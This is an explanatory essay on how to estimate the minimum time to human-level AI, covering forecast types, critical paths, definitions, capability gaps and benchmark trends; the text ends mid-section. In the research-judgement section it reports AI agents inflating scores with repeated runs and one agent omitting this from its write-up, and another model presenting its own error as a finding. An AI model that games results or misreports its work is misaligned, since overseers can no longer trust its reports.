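# The minimum time to human-level AI: how to estimate it and how much weight to give it

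## What a minimum-time estimate says and how one is built

A minimum-time estimate gives the shortest time in which human-level AI could arrive, under stated assumptions about what goes right. Human-level AI means AI that can do what skilled people can do, though estimators differ over which tasks to include. The estimate is mainly useful to people who need time to prepare. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments must prepare before any AI-driven acceleration begins, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once it was under way. Planners in that position need to know both the most likely arrival date and how much earlier human-level AI could arrive.

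Luke Muehlhauser described the usual way to estimate a minimum time in a short 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Forecasters list what current systems lack, then imagine the shortest path to human-level AI. Someone might reason that such AI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logic with statistical learning, that nobody is close to any of these, and that it must therefore be at least 20 years away. Muehlhauser had seen nobody, himself included, base such estimates on much more than gut feeling. He had used this method as part of his reasoning when he confidently predicted that human-level AI would take more than ten years.

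This kind of estimate is weak because the "20 years" may be a guess, even if the list of missing abilities is good. A forecaster can improve it by estimating how long each missing piece would take, working out which pieces can be developed at the same time, and stating what has to go right.

### Four statements that look alike

A sentence such as "human-level AI could arrive by 2030" can mean quite different things. A *hard bound* is the claim that nothing faster is possible, whatever anyone does. A *conditional minimum* is the shortest time it could take if certain named things go right. An *early percentile* of a forecast is a date by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI has only a small chance of existing, such as 10%. A *median forecast* is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

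An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that work on some machine starts in January 2027. Building and testing it takes a year, and nobody can do it faster. Before building can start, the team must find a method that works. It tries one approach a year, and each has a 6% chance of success. The team could already have the right method on the first day, but this is so unlikely that it hardly affects the percentages.

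| Statement | Reasoning | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bound | The team already has the method, and only the year of building remains | January 2028 |
| Conditional minimum | The first approach works | January 2029 |
| Early percentile (10%) | Two approaches give a 12% chance that one has worked | January 2030 |
| Median forecast | Twelve approaches give a 52% chance that one has worked | January 2040 |

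A single set of beliefs yields four dates that span twelve years, so someone who quotes January 2029 and someone who quotes January 2040 may hold the same beliefs.

The conditional minimum in this example has a 6% chance of coming true, but that figure depends entirely on how likely the condition is. If the first approach had been 30% likely to work, January 2029 would also have been the 10% date. Turning a conditional minimum into a probability therefore requires estimating how likely its conditions are. A conditional minimum is the date on which a fast scenario ends, and the *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, not a forecast. A projection becomes a forecast only when someone labels it "most likely".

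Hard bounds are scarce in this field because establishing one requires ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Chan and colleagues mention the kind of facts that could support a bound, such as that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can operate only so fast. Such facts rule out little beyond an instant arrival. A "minimum time" for human-level AI is therefore nearly always conditional, and how informative it is depends on the conditions listed with it.

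A full forecast, with a median and percentiles, must give some weight to things going wrong, whereas a minimum excludes them by assumption. Muehlhauser lists a collapse of society and a loss of will to continue with AI among the events that could upset a forecast. Many published forecasts also exclude a few such events. In one survey, highly cited AI scientists were told to assume no major disruption of science before giving their 10%, 50% and 90% years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that a company will probably have AI researchers it would prefer to the best human team in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is still a forecast rather than a minimum, because it excludes one obstacle and allows for the others.

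Newspapers have mixed these numbers up, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, corrects them at length. In April 2025 the group, which forecasts AI progress, had published a scenario set in 2027, the year its members then thought most likely. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, later compared that year with the result of running the group's new model once with every input at its middle value, which is a different kind of number. The median of one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved by two to three years, from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030 in January 2026.

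A "most likely year" is especially misleading. In the invented example above, January 2029 is the most likely completion date because every later date is less likely. But the chance of finishing on that date is only 6%.

Best guesses also tend to fall too close to the minimum. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) surveyed 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days. When asked for a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could", they gave an average of 27.4 days, only a week less. They actually took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Just 10.8% met their best-case date, and fewer than a third met their best-guess date. For this small group, the best-case date was therefore roughly a 10th percentile, and the best guess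 was well short of a median. Student theses are weak evidence for any number about AI, but someone who has just spent a week imagining the fastest route may err in the same direction.

### Compute, software and hardware

*Compute* is computing power. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or in chips and the time they run. *Training* is the process that produces a model, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Inference* is running the trained model, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the company that made it. *Experiments* are trial runs, usually smaller than the final training run, to test whether an idea helps. All three activities need chips, so a company that uses more chips for one has fewer for the others until it gets more.

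*Hardware progress* means better chips and more of them. *Software progress* means better algorithms, data and training methods on the same hardware. The two multiply, so a developer with four times the compute and an algorithm that needs a third as much compute for the same result can train as if it had twelve times the compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this combined quantity effective training compute. They add a further kind of software progress, post-training enhancements, which draw new abilities out of an existing model, for example by teaching it to use tools or to use more inference compute to reason before it answers.

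For a minimum-time estimate, the main difference between software and hardware is how long improvements take to have an effect. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Over a year or two, orders already placed largely determine how many chips there will be, and most of the uncertainty is about software.

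### The critical path

Suppose a project has three tasks. Two of them, which take 3 and 5 months, can run at the same time. The third takes 4 months and cannot start until both are finished. The project takes 5 + 4 = 9 months, and the 3-month task adds nothing to the total. The 5-month and 4-month tasks form the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The critical path determines the earliest completion date, according to *Ten Best Practices*, part of a guide to project schedules from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

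The 3-month task has two months of slack, so doing it in half the time saves nothing. Shortening the 5-month task helps only until it takes 3 months. If it is cut to 1 month, the project takes 7 months, not 5, because the last task still has to wait for the 3-month task. Similarly, if AI makes programmers ten times faster, the whole project may speed up only until some other step, perhaps a three-month training run, becomes the longest.

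A date calculated by adding up the durations on the critical path is usually too early, even when each duration is a fair guess. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the arithmetic. If two parallel strands each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the step that needs both has only a 36% chance of starting on time (0.6 × 0.6). A third such strand lowers the chance to 22%. This assumes that delays in the strands are independent; if a chip shortage would delay all of them together, the combined chance is higher. Even so, the calculated date becomes less reliable as more strands have to come together.

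GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* recommends simulation as the remedy. A computer picks a random duration for each task from a plausible range, calculates the finish date, and repeats this thousands of times. A tenth of the runs finish by the 10th percentile date, and half finish by the median date. An analyst can instead get a conditional minimum from the same schedule by entering the best-case duration for every task.

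GAO tried this on a medical centre that the Department of Veterans Affairs was building in Las Vegas. The schedule had 6,098 activities, and GAO identified 20 risks by interviewing 14 experts. The building had to be ready by 29 August 2011. The simulation gave a median completion date of 1 March 2012 and less than a 1% chance of completion even by 20 October 2011. The department accepted the building on 14 December 2011, more than three months after the deadline and between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulated dates. One project cannot show whether the method is accurate, and the simulation assumed that managers would take no further steps against the risks, which they may well have done. But it is a fair example of a project that had almost no chance of meeting its deadline and finished near an early percentile of the simulation.

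The critical path is less useful for human-level AI than for a hospital, because builders know what a hospital consists of and no comparable list of activities exists for human-level AI. The minimum comes out too early if the estimator leaves out a necessary discovery, and too late if the list includes an unnecessary ability. Drawing the path still lets other people see such mistakes, which they can't do when the estimate is only a gut feeling that the minimum is about 20 years.

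### What could make it fast

Fast scenarios differ in how they affect the path to human-level AI. In the simplest, companies keep adding chips and improving algorithms at about the recent rate. This requires no new event, but it does require investors to keep paying. It also provides a baseline for judging faster scenarios.

In another scenario, AI automates AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Automated researchers would work faster and in greater numbers than human staff, and the better systems they built would speed up the next round. The idea dates from 1966, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Automating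 AI R&D shortens tasks that consist of thinking and coding much more than steps that consist of waiting.

A government could also start a crash programme, adding money and chips as the United States added money and people to build the atomic bomb and land on the Moon. More chips allow larger training runs and more simultaneous experiments. But a crash programme would add somewhat less than these precedents suggest because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI companies are already investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. New chip factories take years to build, so a government would probably gain most at first by pooling the chips that rival companies already own.

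Finally, someone could find a much better learning method that reaches the same ability with far less data or compute. Muehlhauser names one possible source, a breakthrough in neuroscience that reveals the brain's algorithms for general intelligence. We can't predict the date of such a discovery by extrapolating trends. It could make whole tasks unnecessary, whereas automation and money only shorten tasks or let them overlap. This possibility is a large part of why hard bounds are difficult to defend.

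These scenarios can overlap. For example, automated researchers might find the better method using chips that the crash programme paid for. Estimating a separate speed-up for each scenario and multiplying them together will therefore count some of the gain twice.

### The order of work

An estimator starts by defining which tasks count as human-level and listing what AI still cannot do. They then measure how fast AI is improving and estimate how much automated research could speed this up. The speed-up may run into limits, so they check whether there is enough compute, whether real-world data and feedback arrive quickly enough, and which steps cannot be shortened. Testing, release and adoption take additional time. The estimator puts the steps and their durations into a schedule to find a date, then compares it with typical forecasts to decide how much someone who started from those should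 change their forecast.

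## Deciding what counts as human-level AI and what is still missing

Changing the definition of human-level AI can move a forecast by decades, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Because an occupation consists of tasks, machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

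Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) takes the opposite extreme. It says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, already exists because OpenAI's Astra model meets a definition the consultancy published 13 months earlier. Forrester adds that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague would, abilities that many people would expect of human-level AI.

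### Six definitions

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

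The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more exact definition. The institute put it to LEAP, its panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, in April and May 2026. The table compares these four definitions with the two from the 2023 survey.

| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | Cost | Actual adoption |
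|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Be worth more to the leading AI company than its human software engineers | Not included | No limit, though cost would affect the company's choice | Not required |
| SAR | Be worth more to a company than the best human research team without AI | Not included | No limit, though cost would affect the company's choice | Not required |
| TED-AI | Beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Not included | No limit stated | Not required |
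| LEAP's AGI | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Not included | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour | Not required, but the system must be on sale |
| All tasks | Do every task better than human workers, without help | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Not required |
| All occupations | Do the work of every occupation better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Not required |

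None of the six requires that anyone has replaced workers with AI, so a forecaster could be right about any of these dates while most offices still looked much as they do now.

The AC and SAR tests compare AI alone with people alone, so a company could pass either point and still get better results by using AI and people together. It is also hard to observe when a company passes either point, because no company is likely to run the experiment. Lifland and colleagues once identified the AC by its time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They now consider this a weak method, since it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to ask how much AI speeds up software engineers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a twofold speedup at the time and a 20-fold speedup for an AC.

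Even with LEAP's careful wording, the answer depends partly on how the panellists interpret the criteria, because they forecast when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. A footnote on the same page describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

An estimator should choose the definition that fits the decision the estimate will inform. A government worried about a sudden acceleration in AI research needs a date for SAR, or for something short of it. A ministry planning for unemployment among office workers would do better with LEAP's definition of AGI, and one concerned with builders and nurses needs a definition that includes physical work.

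### Reliability across repeated tries

The next step is to list what AI still cannot do well enough. In late 2026 the main gaps are in reliability, long and loosely specified projects, research judgement, learning on the job, visual perception and physical skill.

A model that usually gets an easy question right may still fail on another try, or when someone changes a detail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had solved the first question in each set. Each of 18 models then answered every question six times.

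Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a set correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. If a model got *c* of its six tries right on a question, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*c*,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *c*. For five correct tries out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The researchers multiply the results for the four questions and average the products over all the sets.

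The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Small gaps between models on single tries became large on whole sets. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole sets.

Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer would therefore fix very little.

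These results do not show that people are more reliable than the models, because Kelly and colleagues did not give people the repeated test. When people answered the first question of each set, 90.8% of their answers were correct. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random selection of easy questions.

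Reliability matters most in long projects, because errors accumulate. If an agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) had a 99% chance of getting each step right, it would finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. A person with the same error rate would notice and correct many of the mistakes. Whole projects measure an agent's ability to do this better than single questions do.

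### Long and loosely specified projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the projects include architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications, and the agent has to do the whole job.

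The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the best agent still failed most projects.

Unlike freelancers, who usually get a brief, staff in an organisation often have to work out for themselves what colleagues want. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the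 work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A mistake like this is worse than a wrong answer to a simple question, because a careless reader could base further work on it.

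The missing criteria may be the hardest ones, so the 65% does not mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the work. But scores like this can also hide progress until AI suddenly performs a task well enough. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

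### Research judgement

Researchers have to decide which ideas deserve a proper test, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and one of the original authors graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for experiments.

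The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' decisions were the problem. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human researchers had tried first, but dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying something else. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the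 same failures, although that model spent all its money in just over two days.

The sample was only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the question in their own way. Several of the researchers who ran the study acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The scores were so low that these biases probably did not decide the outcome. A bigger limitation is the age of the models, which date from mid-2026. The study also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI R&D.

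Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a more objective measure. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving an already trained model, then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access.

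On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for this. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores, yet Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 did so only in passing. A company using such agents would have to check everything they reported.

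The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included SDPO, but neither model matched the original result. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only difficulty.

The 15% does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. SDPO is a single invention, and Owen and Bye chose it after its human inventors had already succeeded. Many good researchers with the same computing budget would also have failed to invent something as useful, but the test had no human group, so we don't know how many.

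Models do much better at research tasks with a clear measure of success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those who used Opus 4.6, an older model. The participants still supplied some of the judgement.

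### Learning on the job

A new employee who keeps making the same mistakes for a month will probably lose the job. Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice by having them play *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game that can take people dozens of playthroughs to master. Epoch gave the models the rulebook, a list of cards and a map, and encouraged them to take notes. It reported in July 2026 that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21.

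This changed within months. GPT-6 Astra's average score was above the median human's, partly because the model exploited a single overpowered card to get a perfect score in more than half its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch has now banned the card. More recent results are harder to dismiss. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten playthroughs, almost as much as people do.

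Learning a game is easier than learning a job in at least one way, because a game gives a score at the end of each playthrough, while feedback at work is often vague and late. Workers also have to remember what they have learned, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged rules about exploration early in their six-day project and ignored them later. *EdgeBench* (2026), a test built by ByteDance researchers, comes somewhat closer to a job. An agent works on each of its 134 tasks for at least 12 hours and receives feedback throughout, so researchers can see whether it improves within the task.

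### Visual perception and physical skill

In *Humanity's First Exam*, an AI judge attributed 73% of the models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and a second AI judge arrived at 72%. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. People showed the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on the visual questions and their lowest on the mathematical ones.

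Letting a model reason for longer hardly helped on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score on these questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. A model that has misread a picture will reason from the wrong facts, however long it takes. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the visual questions, so this weakness differs greatly between models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

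None of these studies involved a robot, so they provide almost no evidence about physical skill. Driverless taxis, the most familiar success in this area, already carry passengers, but only in chosen areas and with remote staff who can help when a car gets stuck. Work such as plumbing or nursing also requires handling varied objects in places that nobody has prepared for a machine. Someone whose definition includes physical work therefore has much weaker evidence about how far AI still has to go.

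### Whether present methods can close the gaps

In a survey of AI researchers published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

One argument for this view is that AI learns less efficiently than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers of driverless cars have needed data from millions of miles. Most jobs keep producing situations that differ from anything in the training data. If AI needs many examples of each new thing, it will keep failing in those situations, and more computing power may not help if the examples do not exist. On this view, human-level AI cannot be built until researchers find a different way for it to learn.

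However, an AI may not need to learn as efficiently as a person. It can read far more than any person, try many approaches at once and work without rest. These advantages could make up for inefficient learning where attempts take little time and money and the AI can tell whether one has worked. They help less where each attempt takes months, or where a mistake could injure someone.

Results since the AAAI survey have weakened the sceptical case. The entire rise on the Remote Labor Index came after the survey. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. They still win at most about 20% at the hardest setting. AI has also produced new ideas in mathematics, including in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November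 2026, so it is no longer plausible that present systems can only repeat what they have read.

These gains do not prove the survey's respondents wrong, because the question was about scaling up the approaches of the time. Developers have since used more compute, but they have also changed how they train models and what tools they give them. It may be that scaling alone would have failed and that ordinary research keeps supplying what was missing.

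For a minimum-time estimate, the important disagreement is whether steady improvement will close all the remaining gaps or whether any of them needs a rare discovery. In July 2026, models' failure to improve with practice at the board game looked like a good candidate for a basic limitation, but by the end of the year the newest models had largely overcome it in that game. Research judgement is now the more serious candidate. Mathematics provides only partial evidence about it, because a computer can check a proof but cannot easily check whether a research question was worth asking.

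A conditional minimum can assume that steady improvement will be enough, and this assumption is easier to defend now than it was in March 2025.

### What has to come before automated research

Some gaps have to close before AI can automate AI research, and automated researchers could then work on the others. A company that relied only on AI researchers would need them to choose good questions, finish long projects, remember what they had learned and report their results honestly. Repeated training runs like those that Owen and Bye caught would be particularly harmful if nobody checked the inflated results and other AI researchers built on them.

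AI systems doing research wouldn't need to be perfectly reliable, since human researchers often make mistakes too. But they would have to find their errors before wasting much time and computing power. For example, they would need to catch a flaw in the plan for a three-month training run, while a flaw in a ten-dollar experiment would hardly matter.

Research judgement might improve quickly if AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, because developers could then train a model by rewarding it whenever an AI reviewer rates its research highly. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

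AI could also speed up research a great deal before it has good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined measures, which agents already do well. If most of it is improving such measures, people could keep choosing the questions while AI did nearly everything else. Anyone who assumed no speed-up before SAR would then estimate too late a date.

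Visual perception mostly doesn't need to be solved before AI research can be automated. Researchers often look at charts, but software can usually give a model the same numbers as text. Visual perception is also a suitable problem for automated researchers to work on, because tests with clear right answers already exist and agents do best when they can measure success.

Physical skill can also come later, but automated research would close only part of that gap. It could produce better software for controlling robots, while people would still have to build the robots and test them in real homes and workplaces. These steps count toward the minimum time for AI that can do all tasks or all occupations, but not for SAR, TED-AI or LEAP's AGI.

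## Measuring how fast AI is improving now

To turn a list of missing abilities into a date, an estimator needs to know how quickly AI is gaining them. If the remaining work would take six years at last year's pace, it would take three at twice that pace, even if nothing speeds up further. Estimators work out the current pace mainly from the length of tasks that AI can complete, combined scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI), and records inside AI companies.

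### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For most tasks, METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

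An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For example, if *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task.

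A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

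METR times people who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. The tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

### The doubling time

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, gave the same figure for the whole period but a much shorter doubling time for recent models.

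| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Recent progress was also faster on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, but the new tasks made the difference larger. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so measured progress between those models was faster.

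Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take people two minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

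GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour. Most of the doublings between them were in this easy stretch, so the trend since 2023 probably exaggerates how fast AI was improving at the time. Later doublings don't have this problem.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks the model fails at. In January 2026 it had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had timed people on five of them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

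The uncertainty is already very large below that point. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The horizon could therefore have barely changed or grown more than twelvefold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, still found the result informative. In January her median guess for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, and by March that already felt much too conservative to her.

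Longer tasks would help, but timing someone on a month-long task takes a month, and by then a company may have released a better model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

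Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can write a program that marks work like this, so it is difficult to measure and difficult to train models to do.

Time horizons therefore give a starting rate of progress for work that a computer can check. If research judgement is improving more slowly and automated research depends on it, then judgement limits how soon research can be automated, and an estimate based on a four-month doubling time for software tasks will give too early a date for human-level AI.

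### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics, on a comparable scale, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

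Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units higher has an 88% chance. As long as some models have taken both an old test and a new one, the formula can put all the models on one scale, including those that took only one of the tests.

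Epoch AI then rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. However, the slope, the number of points gained per year, can be compared between periods. If the best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, one year now brings as much measured progress as 1.9 years did before.

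A one-time jump can look like a steeper slope. If a score usually rises 10 points a year and a new technique adds nine points once, the score rises 19 points that year but only 10 the next. To tell a jump from a steeper slope, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results for reasoning models showed both a jump and a slope two to three times as steep.

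Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data do not determine how fast progress will be. The three measures also consist mostly of programming and mathematics. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so public results lag behind internal progress. METR got a closer look at Anthropic and published what it could in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews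 and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

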